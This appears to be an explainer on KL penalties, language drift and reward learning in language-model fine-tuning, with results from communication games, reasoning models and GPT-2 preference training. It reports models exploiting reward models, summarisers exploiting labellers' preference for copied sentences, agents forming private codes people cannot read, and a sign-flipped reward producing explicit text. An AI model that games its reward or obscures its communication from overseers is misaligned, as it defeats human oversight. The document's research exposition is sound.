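Lee and colleagues also gave the French-English agent an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. Together with the language-model reward, this makes their objective resemble KL control. Write m for the message, r(m) for the task reward and ρ(m) for the probability under the language model. For one French sentence, leaving out grounding, the objective is roughly

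J(π) = E[r(m)] + b E[log ρ(m)] + a H(π)

where b is the weight on the language model (β_LM in the paper) and a is the weight on entropy relative to the reward. If a and b are equal, the last two terms are exactly −a KL(π, ρ). Lee and colleagues chose the two weights separately by a search over possible values. The optimum for a fixed partner is

π∗(m) ∝ ρ(m)^(b/a) exp(r(m)/a)

As in the CartPole tests, unequal weights raise ρ to a power. Two messages might earn the same task reward, with one twice as probable as the other under ρ. At the optimum, that message is still twice as probable when a = b, but 2⁵ = 32 times as probable when b = 5a. A large b/a would therefore lead to too many common words, as in the experiment, although the mismatch between the language model's training data and the captions probably contributed too.

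The resemblance is not exact. The training procedure encourages entropy at each token but does not account for that token's effect on the entropy of later ones. The reward also changes as the English-German agent learns.

A more important difference from *Sequence Tutor* is that the prior was a separate language model rather than a frozen copy of the policy. It did not take the French sentence as input, so it assigned the same probability to a message whether or not the translation was right. If the agent began to write "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, its partner could learn the new meanings, and the task reward need not fall. The language-model reward would hardly change either, because captions about cats and dogs are similarly common.

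A frozen copy of the French-English agent would penalise the swap. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.001 as translations of the French word *chat*, choosing "dog" instead of "cat" lowers log ρ by 6.8 nats. Lee and colleagues did not test such a prior. Grounding gave the agent some of the same information, since a picture of a cat is a poor match for a caption about a dog.

### Repeating the translation game

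Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the game but replaced REINFORCE with a method that passes an approximate gradient from the English-German agent back through the message. German BLEU rose by 11.3 points and English BLEU fell by 10.2, so drift does not depend on one reinforcement learning algorithm. Limiting message length reduced the drop in English BLEU to 6.0 points.

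They also measured form and meaning separately. They measured form by the probability of the messages under a language model, and meaning by whether an image-matching network could use each message to find the right picture among 20. Both measures got worse as English BLEU fell.

Lu and colleagues then tried adding supervised training on the original translation data, much as Lewis and colleagues had done. With a weight of 0.1 on the supervised loss, German BLEU rose by 11.8 points, but the English still drifted. A weight of 5 stopped the drift, but German BLEU was 3.6 points lower than with their own method. They thought the original data set was limiting the agents, which is plausible because the data came from TED talks and the task involved image captions.

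Lu and colleagues' own method, seeded iterated learning, works in rounds. A copy of the agents trains briefly on the task, and the copied French-English agent then writes a set of messages. The original French-English agent trains briefly to imitate those messages, and the next round starts from the result. The idea is that brief imitation passes on regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. German BLEU rose by 12.6 points, and English BLEU stayed at its pretrained level. The tendency to drift remained, though. When they stopped the rounds and returned to ordinary training, English BLEU began to fall sharply while German BLEU continued to rise.

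### Drift in reasoning models

Recent reasoning models show a similar effect. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers often reward only the answer. The same network writes and reads the steps, so both sides of the exchange train together, as in the first negotiation experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its training included a KL penalty, but the coefficient was only 0.001 and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to limit the total change. In a test on a smaller model, the language became steadily less consistent unless the team added a reward for using the target language, which slightly reduced coding performance. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning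 in Chinese or German reasoned in that language 0.0% of the time. A consistency reward raised the figure to as much as 99.9%, but performance fell. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that mixing increased with the difficulty of the task and occurred mainly in the reasoning, while answers usually stayed in the user's language. Consistency rewards can also fail, as in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which describes a model that filled its reasoning with English and Chinese words but included enough of the target language to pass an automatic check. There is weaker evidence about legibility in general. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave partial reasoning from 12 models to weaker models and found that reasoning from the more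 accurate ones tended to be less helpful. The correlation was only −0.39, and the 12 models differed in many ways besides their reward training.

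## Adding a language-model prior to communication games

Havrylov and Titov (2017) used a language model to keep agents' messages close to English before Lee and colleagues did. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, which appeared six months after the RL Tuner paper, they penalised an agent for the KL divergence of its messages from a language model trained on image captions. They explained the penalty through variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn compressed codes for data, rather than through control theory. Their agents started untrained, so the penalty pulled their messages toward English instead of preserving English they had already learned.

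### A game with 128 photographs

One network, the sender, sees a photograph and writes a message of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. Another network, the receiver, reads the message and has to pick out the photograph from a set of 128, where random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The sender never sees the other 127 photographs, so its message has to distinguish its photograph from almost any other.

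A variational autoencoder treats each observation as the product of a hidden variable. Here the photograph t is the observation and the message m is the hidden variable. The language model ρ(m), which the paper writes as p_ω, gives the probability of each message before anyone sees the photograph. The receiver supplies p(t | m), the probability of the photograph given the message. The total probability of the photograph is a sum over every possible message, which is too large to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

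log p(t) ≥ E[log p(t | m)] − KL(π(m | t), ρ(m))

The sender is π(m | t), and m is a message sampled from it. The right-hand side is the same penalised objective from control theory, with log p(t | m) as the reward and β = 1. Its optimum, π∗(m | t) ∝ ρ(m) p(t | m), is Bayes' rule. Havrylov and Titov noted that their system fits this account only loosely, because their receiver minimises a slightly different loss, which requires it to score the correct photograph above each of the others by a fixed margin.

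Training the sender is difficult because its symbols are discrete. A small change in its probabilities usually leaves the chosen symbol the same, so the choice has no useful derivative. REINFORCE avoids derivatives of the choice, but its gradient estimates are very noisy when there are many possible messages. Havrylov and Titov got better results with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. To choose a symbol, the program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each symbol's log-probability and takes the symbol with the highest total. This is equivalent to sampling from the sender's probabilities. To compute the gradient, the program replaces the choice with a smooth weighting of all the symbols. The receiver still reads discrete symbols, and the sender gets an approximate derivative.

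The approximation is biased, but after 400 updates it was almost always within 90 degrees of the true gradient, which is enough to make progress. REINFORCE usually took five times as many updates. For the KL penalty, Havrylov and Titov sampled one message per photograph, computed log π(m | t) − log ρ(m), and passed the gradient back the same way.

### A lower success rate and more English-like messages

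They trained the language model on captions for half of the training photographs and the agents on the other half. For comparison, they trained a receiver on human captions. They also computed an omission score, which measures how much the probability of the correct photograph falls when the most important word is deleted.

| | Success rate | Training updates | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95.65% | 27,600 | 0.193 |
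| KL penalty | 52.51% | 11,600 | 0.258 |
| Human captions | 52.51% | 16,100 | 0.287 |

The penalty cut the success rate by almost half, to about the level of human captions. It also brought the omission score closer to that of captions, in which a few nouns and adjectives carry most of the information. Without the penalty, information was more evenly distributed, and Havrylov and Titov suggested that the symbols worked more like letters or syllables than words. The two success rates match to two decimal places, which would be unlikely with some 40,000 test photographs even if the systems were equally good. Havrylov and Titov call the rates only "similar", so one may be a misprint.

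Some of the lost success follows from the choice of prior. The language model does not see the photograph, so the average penalty over all photographs is

I(t, m) + KL(π(m), ρ(m))

where π(m) is the overall distribution of messages. I(t, m) is the mutual information, a measure of how much a message reveals about its photograph. The sender therefore pays for unusual English and also for being informative. Identifying one photograph out of 128 every time costs at least log 128, or 4.85 nats, even if the messages as a whole look exactly like captions. A sender that ignored the photograph and wrote random captions would pay nothing.

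Havrylov and Titov called the penalty a weak form of grounding because it did not force words to keep their meanings, so "red" could come to mean blue. They did not measure how often this happened, so the omission scores are evidence about the messages' form, not their meaning.

As a remedy, they proposed training the sender on human captions as well as on the game. Its captions then matched human ones about as closely as those of a sender trained on captions alone (BLEU 0.195 for both), so playing the game had no visible effect on caption quality. They reported no success rate for this sender, so it is unclear how much the captions helped or hindered the game.

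### Fine-tuning a captioning model

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a KL penalty for the same purpose it serves in language-model fine-tuning today. Their speaker was a pretrained captioning model, and they penalised its divergence from the pretrained version, citing Havrylov and Titov. This prior is conditioned on the picture, so an ordinary caption incurs no penalty, however much it reveals about the picture.

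The pictures were cartoon scenes featuring two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker described one picture, and a listener had to choose between it and a similar one. Lazaridou and colleagues trained each speaker with REINFORCE while its listener also learned. They then tested the speaker with that listener, with a frozen listener pretrained on human captions, and with people, who made 400 choices per speaker.

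They compared the penalty with two other approaches, multi-task training and reranking. Multi-task training kept training the speaker on captions while it played, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 on the caption loss. In reranking, a frozen captioning model generated 20 candidate captions, and a small additional network learned to choose one. One reranker, the product of experts, learned a direct preference for each candidate and could multiply it by the caption's original probability. The other, the noisy channel, estimated how likely a listener was to pick the right picture after reading the caption and multiplied that by the caption's probability.

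The last column gives the log-probability of the messages under a separate language model. A lower number means less natural English.

| Speaker | Training partner | Frozen listener | People | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started untrained | 98% | | 50% | |
| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 73% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward, no KL penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | −11.8 |
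| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Product of experts, learned preference only | 92% | 81% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Product of experts with caption probability | 91% | 83% | 78% | −9.0 |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% | −10.0 |

Without the penalty, the speaker described one picture as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With the penalty, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", a normal sentence with the wrong preposition. The penalty lowered success with the training partner by 3 points and raised success with people by 7, about twice the standard error.

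But people did better still with the original captioning model. As in the dialogue experiments, the penalty limited the damage from reward training but didn't produce a better model than the prior. Multi-task training scored much higher than the penalty when the partner was listening, but had no clear advantage with people, so most of its extra success depended on conventions only the partner had learned.

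The noisy channel was the only speaker in the table that did significantly better than the captioning model with human listeners. Reranking also limits how far the output can diverge from the sampling distribution. A caption can be chosen only if it is among the 20 sampled candidates, so its probability can rise to at most 20 times its sampling probability, and the KL divergence is at most log 20, or 3.0 nats.

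However, the rerankers saw both pictures, while the fine-tuned speakers saw only the one they were describing. A fine-tuned speaker could learn to mention details that are often distinctive, but it could not check whether the other picture shared them. The rerankers' advantage may have come from this extra information as well as from freezing the captioning model. Lazaridou and colleagues also expected reranking to work poorly with a general model such as GPT-2, because 20 samples might not include anything suited to the situation.

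### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divided language drift into three types, including structural and semantic drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar, as in "camping camping". Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. For example, one reranker produced "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. The researchers measured semantic drift by the probability that a captioning model given the picture assigned to the message. The KL penalty reduced both structural and semantic drift.

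Pragmatic drift happens when the speaker and its partner agree on an interpretation that a person would not share. In one game the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The partner chose the right picture, but a person could only have guessed.

To isolate this effect, Lazaridou and colleagues had a reranker choose among captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. As more of the system learned from the reward, the agents increasingly used these accurate English sentences as a private code. When only the reranker learned, the partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When the speaker's image-processing network learned too, the figures were 92% and 90%, and when both agents' image networks learned, they were 96% and 88%.

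A KL penalty gives little protection against this. If the pretrained model gives two true captions similar probabilities, the speaker can use the choice between them as a signal while adding about log 2, or 0.7 nats, to the KL divergence. A frozen listener, like the frozen partner in the negotiation experiments, cannot learn such a code. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained the KL-penalised speaker with the frozen listener, its success with people rose from 69% to 75%. The noisy channel, which had drifted little, improved from 86% to 87%.

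### Seeded iterated learning

The penalty did much worse in an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who developed seeded iterated learning, a method that alternates training on the translation game with brief imitation. In an appendix, they added a KL penalty toward a language model trained on English captions. With a coefficient of 0.1, the agents did worse in both English and German than with no penalty, and other coefficients were no better. When they removed the entropy term, leaving a log-prior reward, the agents did better than with no penalty, but their English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning.

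They argued that the entropy term made drift worse by encouraging exploration. A related explanation is the choice of prior. As in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the prior did not see the French sentence, so the entropy term rewarded the agent for varying its English regardless of what the French meant. The experiment is therefore evidence against this kind of prior, but not against the usual choice, a frozen copy of the policy.

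Their main results were consistent with the idea that brief imitation filters out irregular habits. After 4,000 steps of training on the game, the imitation lasted only 200 steps, and the imitator's messages were usually more probable under a language model than the messages it had copied.

A smaller game with an artificial language gave mixed support for their explanation. Long imitation did no harm when the imitator copied only the teacher's top choices, but it made the language worse, as the explanation predicts, when the imitator copied the teacher's full probabilities.

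Multi-task training performed closer to seeded iterated learning than its results at extreme settings suggest. With a weight of 1 on the supervised loss, it reached 27.35 BLEU in German and 29.73 in English, compared with 28.29 and 29.40 for seeded iterated learning. In a small human evaluation, people who could see the French sentence preferred the iterated-learning translations to the pretrained agent's 60% of the time, but this could be chance (p = 0.21). They preferred the pretrained agent's translations to those of the agent trained on the game alone 75% of the time, which supports using English BLEU to measure drift.

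Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained the agents for longer in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. After about 150,000 steps, the English of the multi-task agents suddenly collapsed. A greater weight on the supervised loss only delayed this and lowered the task score. Early in training, the gradients from the game and from the supervised data were roughly perpendicular, but at the time of the collapse they began to point in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its agents gave human translations a lower probability.

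The supervised variant adds the supervised loss while the copied agents play the game and leaves the imitation stage unchanged. It avoided the collapse and had the highest English BLEU of the methods tested. It also gave human translations a higher probability than plain seeded iterated learning did, though not as high as multi-task training did.

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2022), in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, could not reproduce the original success of seeded iterated learning. They also found that ordinary REINFORCE drifted much less than earlier papers had reported, possibly because their own agents were better pretrained. They proposed a KL penalty toward a moving average of the policy's recent weights. This reduced drift without lowering the task score, although a moving prior does not limit how far the policy can end up from its starting point.

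They also found that the English-German agent translated human English better after the game than before, even when its partner's English had drifted. Drift in the partner's language may matter less if developers need the agent only to understand people and not to write.

### Elastic Reset

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023) proposed periodically moving the policy back toward the pretrained model. The method keeps a moving average of the policy's weights during training. At each reset, it replaces the policy with this average, then replaces the average with the pretrained model. The policy loses some of its recent drift but keeps much of what it has learned.

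They tested it on the translation game with larger Transformer models, averaging over five runs.

| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| French-English agent frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Task reward | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Task reward + KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Task reward + supervised loss | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty recovered only 1.2 of the 6.7 points of English BLEU lost under the task reward. Elastic Reset recovered all 6.7 but lost 0.3 points of German BLEU. Seeded iterated learning again did worse than training on the task reward alone, despite extensive tuning and correspondence with its inventors.

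Noukhovitch and colleagues described their baseline as a simulation of the standard KL penalty. But the prior was a language model trained on the English side of the TED talks, and it did not take the French sentence as input. The result shows that a weak penalty (coefficient 0.05) toward general English did little to prevent drift, but not how well a frozen copy of the French-English agent would have worked.

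Their other experiments did use a frozen copy. In one, they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 to complete film reviews as positively as possible, and measured drift by the model's perplexity on real reviews. Elastic Reset finished with a sentiment score of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.32, compared with 0.596 and 33.45 for the KL penalty, which is within the margin of error. But during training, Elastic Reset drifted less at any given reward. Raising the KL coefficient also improved the trade-off between reward and drift, but slowed training. Elastic Reset with no penalty matched the best results of the penalty alone, and adding a very small penalty to Elastic Reset worked best.

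They also trained LLaMA-7B, a larger language model, to answer technical questions. With the KL penalty alone, the share of programming problems it solved on the first try fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset and the same KL coefficient, it stayed at 11.0%. The programming test has only 164 problems, so the drop is about five problems, but it illustrates how a model can stay fluent under a KL penalty and still lose other abilities.

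### Forgetting without a penalty

Language drift is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities while learning a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes surprisingly little forgetting, even with no KL penalty. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some versions learned from example answers, and others from a reward for correct answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reward-trained versions kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated tests, while the versions trained on example answers lost much more.

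To find out why, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many policies could be perfect. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognising pictures of clothing. KL(ρ, π), measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both kinds of training. KL(π, ρ), the order used in the penalty, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL(ρ, π) explained 71%.

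They then worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the behaviour the network learned, not on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually finds nearby behaviour because it is on-policy, meaning that it learns from the model's own current output. In another test, on science questions, methods that learned from the model's own answers changed the model less than methods that used answers from elsewhere, whether or not they also learned from mistakes.

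Suppose a question has two correct answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 under ρ, and one wrong answer with probability 0.2. The always-correct policy closest to ρ keeps the three-to-one ratio between the correct answers, which gives them probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and a divergence of 0.22 nats. The KL-penalised optimum approaches this policy as β approaches zero. Supervised training on examples that all use the rarer answer would lead to a divergence of 1.61 nats.

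Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward reaches the closest perfect policy. They treated each update as discarding the wrong answers and fitting the model to the rest. Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this, because they favour the more likely answer. In the example, with one adjustable parameter per answer and very small steps, the two correct answers have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09 when accuracy reaches 99%. The divergence is then 0.27 nats, still far below 1.61, but the model's answers have lost some of their variety.

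Other work supports the main finding. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared several model families and also attributed the lower forgetting mainly to on-policy data rather than KL regularisation. It found that data sampled from the model at the start of each pass through the training set could be enough. In seeded iterated learning, the imitator similarly learns from a recent copy of itself, which may partly explain why the method preserved English in the original experiments. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple one-token model and finds that even correct examples can cause forgetting if the model also has to learn their style.

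These results differ from those in the communication games, where on-policy training turned captions into "camping camping", because the rewards worked differently. The mathematics and science tasks had a fixed reward for correct answers, and the pretrained model could already produce some of them in ordinary language. In the games, the partner was learning too, so a strange message could become a successful one. Among solutions that earn the reward, on-policy learning favours those close to the pretrained model, but it does not prevent the reward from favouring bad output.

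Developers of recent models have often dropped the penalty where a program can check the answers. In *Lecture 10* (2026) of a course on training language models, Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples and argues that rewards from these checks are much less prone to exploitation than reward models. A small KL penalty did make training collapses less severe when Lambert and colleagues trained agents to use a computer terminal, but it also lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final version.

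## Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences, 2019

No program can check whether a story is cheerful or a summary is useful, so the reward for such tasks has to come from people. But people are too slow to score the millions of outputs that reinforcement learning uses. Preference learning therefore trains a network, called a reward model, on a few thousand human judgments and uses it to score everything else. In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined a reward model with a pretrained language model and a KL penalty. They took the idea of a reward model from earlier work on video games and simulated robots, which had no pretrained language model to stay close to.

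### Preference learning in games and robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained Atari players and simulated robots that never saw the score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model gave each clip a total reward and predicted the choice from the two totals:

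P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Training adjusted the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices people made. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

These agents started with random weights, so there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. The robots learned with trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update moves the policy but not how far it moves in total. People compared new clips throughout training, which kept the agents from exploiting the reward model, because people soon saw any behaviour it overrated and marked it down. In a test with simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

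Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave their agents a better starting point by first training each one to imitate a human player. During reinforcement learning, they kept an extra loss that held the values of the player's recorded actions above those of the alternatives. This loss tied the agent to a data set, much as the likelihood term did in the summarisation work by Paulus and colleagues, but it involved no frozen model or measure of divergence.

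Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether agents would exploit a reward model that had stopped learning. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning, and their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed. They saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that fresh labels were an effective defence in Atari.

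Collecting new labels during training corrects an exploit only after the agent has found it, and it requires people to stay available. A KL penalty needs no new labels, but it does need a starting model whose output is already reasonably good. GPT-2 met that requirement because it already wrote passable English, which a network with random weights can't do.

### How the training worked

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on text from the web. For two story-writing tasks, they trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. They also lowered the model's temperature, which shifts probability toward the more likely tokens, to improve its samples. They called the resulting model ρ and started the policy π as an exact copy of it.

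The program sampled four outputs for each prompt, and a labeller hired through Scale AI picked the best. In an earlier version of the task, labellers scored outputs from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy changed.

The reward model started from the weights of ρ, because scoring text requires an understanding of language, with a new final layer that returned a single number r. The team extended the rule for two clips to four options, so the predicted probability of each option was its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) for all four. They then rescaled r to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on text from ρ.

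Finally, they trained π on two million outputs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to trust region policy optimization that discourages large changes in any single update. For a prompt x and an output y, the reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Suppose π writes a sentence 100 times as often as ρ does. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the sentence loses 0.46 points, about half a standard deviation of reward. A sentence that π writes less often than ρ gains points. The KL penalty is the average of the second term over the policy's own outputs. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at different divergences, so in some experiments the program raised β slightly whenever the divergence was above a chosen target and lowered it whenever it was below.

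### Three reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the term, including acting as an entropy bonus and keeping the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. When labellers have judged only text from ρ, the reward model's score for very different text is unreliable, like a Q-network's estimate for a token that never appears in the recordings.

The third purpose applied only to the story tasks, where the penalty was part of the task definition. The team asked labellers about style and relied on the KL term to keep the stories coherent and on topic. Even a reward model that predicted the labellers perfectly would therefore have needed the penalty. The music rules in *Sequence Tutor* were also incomplete, but here the team deliberately left coherence out of what it asked labellers to judge, so choosing β partly meant deciding what the stories should be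 like.

### Cheerful and descriptive stories

In the story tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a novel and wrote 24 more. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The KL target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, or about 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token.

The table gives the share of prompts for which labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons. Each figure covers 1,024 prompts, and three labellers voted on each prompt.

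| Compared with | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained on a sentiment classifier | 77% | |
| A model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| A model trained on 5,000 comparisons collected during training | 50% | 48% |

The classifier was trained on Amazon product reviews, so its scores were a poor measure of positive sentiment in fiction. 5,000 human preferences were enough to produce a clearly better reward.

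Unlike in the Pong experiment, collecting labels during training made no difference. The penalty may be the reason, since a policy within 10 nats of ρ should mostly write text that the early labels cover, but the team did not run the same comparison without a penalty. They suggested another explanation, that these tasks need very little data because a pretrained language model can already learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples.

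The percentages also don't measure coherence, because labellers answered the same question about style in the evaluation as in training. The published samples are better evidence of coherence. They read like ordinary fiction, although the characters smile very often. For example, after a passage in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station, one continuation from the tuned model begins "He turned to them with a smile."

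### What happened without the penalty

To study the objective with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues set the reward to the sentiment classifier's log odds that the text was positive. They trained one policy on this reward alone and another with an entropy bonus but no log ρ term.

The policy with neither term wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" after all three prompts in the published samples. The policy with the entropy bonus wrote varied gibberish, much of it containing the phrase "Love this ride instantly". Both had a mean score of about 8.0, which corresponds to the classifier assigning a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

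Both results agree with the theory, since neither objective contains any preference for English. The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its confidence about gibberish also shows a reward model being used outside its valid range. On this evidence, the log ρ term was necessary for fluent text, but the experiment did not include a log-prior reward, so it does not show whether the term would have been sufficient.

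Because the reward was known, the team could also compare their trained policies with the theoretical optimum. They sampled many continuations from ρ, weighted each one by exp(r/β), and computed the average reward at each level of KL divergence from ρ. After the usual two million training outputs, the policies got substantially less reward than the optimum at the same KL. Much longer training closed most of the gap.

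This check works only for small divergences. When the divergence is 10 nats, a typical output of the policy is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under ρ, so it would take tens of thousands of samples from ρ to get such an output once. At 20 nats it would take hundreds of millions. The trained policies kept gaining reward at divergences where it was no longer practical for the team to estimate the optimum.

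### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles (β = 0.1) and Reddit posts (β = 0.03). They collected 60,000 comparisons for each dataset, mostly during training. The table gives the share of texts for which labellers preferred the resulting model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 96% | 91% |
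| A model trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| A model trained on 60,000 comparisons collected beforehand | 64% | 65% |

The model beat the human-written summaries by such a wide margin that the result was a warning sign. It was mostly copying whole sentences from the source, which labellers liked. OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of sentences in each model's summaries that did not appear in the source. The researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy.

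| | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written summaries | 98.9% | 96.7% | | |
| Untuned model | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on comparisons | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

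Copying had an advantage, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually true. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They suspected labellers had found a quick rule, which OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it." On the Reddit task, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

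The KL penalty did little to discourage copying, partly because the untuned model, ρ, already copied some sentences. On news articles, about 8.3% of its sentences were copies. A policy that always copies, but otherwise chooses as ρ would, has a divergence of −log 0.083, or 2.5 nats, per sentence. At β = 0.1, the resulting penalty is a quarter of a standard deviation of reward. For Reddit posts, where 3.7% of sentences were copies and β was 0.03, it is only a tenth of a standard deviation. This estimate simplifies by treating each sentence as a separate choice, but the penalty was clearly small compared with the reward a policy could gain from the labellers' preference for copying.

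In theory, the penalty would hardly have restrained the Reddit model. With β = 0.03, an advantage of one standard deviation in reward multiplies a summary's relative probability at the optimum by exp(1/0.03), or about 300 trillion. The limited length of training and PPO's limit on each update probably did much to keep that policy near ρ.

Labellers preferred the summaries of the model whose labels were collected during training to those of the model whose labels all came from ρ, so for summaries a penalty at these settings did not make up for the lack of fresh labels. The team noted a similar gap in ROUGE scores but warned that it could be largely noise, since training runs varied considerably.

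Starting from a model already trained on human-written summaries led to much less copying but many more false statements, and labellers liked the results less. Either the starting weights or the different prior could explain the change.

### The reversed reward

During the project, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore stayed fluent while learning to write text that labellers would rate very low. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote only these, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

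The account is brief, and the signs need some care. Reversing the whole of R would reverse the penalty as well, so the policy would earn points for moving away from ρ. That would explain the expected gibberish. Reversing the penalty a second time restores its normal direction, and the objective becomes

−E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, ρ)

This reading fits the outcome. Training pushed the policy toward the lowest score the reward model could give while keeping it close to natural language. The optimum is proportional to ρ exp(−r/β), the usual formula with the sign of the reward flipped.

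The KL penalty worked normally throughout. It kept the text grammatical and fluent, which made the result worse, because a model trained without it would have written harmless nonsense. A KL penalty helps a policy keep the abilities of ρ, but it gives little protection when the reward trains the policy to use those abilities for the wrong goal.

The size of the divergence also explains how the content could change so completely. If a kind of text makes up one in 1,000 samples from ρ, a policy can produce only that kind while diverging from ρ by as little as log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The 10 nats allowed in the published sentiment experiment would be enough for any kind of text that makes up at least one in 22,000 samples. A model trained on web pages and novels almost certainly produces explicit scenes more often than that. The bug is therefore also evidence against relying on the penalty to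 keep stories on topic, at least at a divergence of 10 nats.

The evidence is a single accident, with no published samples, coefficient or measured divergence. But the mechanism follows from the formula, and it applies equally to a reward that is wrong for other reasons. In the summarisation experiments, the reward's sign was correct, and the penalty still let the model learn the labellers' shortcut.

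New labels would not have helped either, because labellers could only rate the explicit text low, and a low rating now counted in its favour. Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any labeller halt training, much as a cord in Toyota's factories lets any worker stop the production line.

### A learned reward with no KL term

At about the same time, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, also trained summarisers on a reward learned from human ratings. The ratings came from an existing set covering 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. ROUGE-2 had a rank correlation of 0.26 with those ratings, while the best learned reward reached 0.51 without a reference summary.

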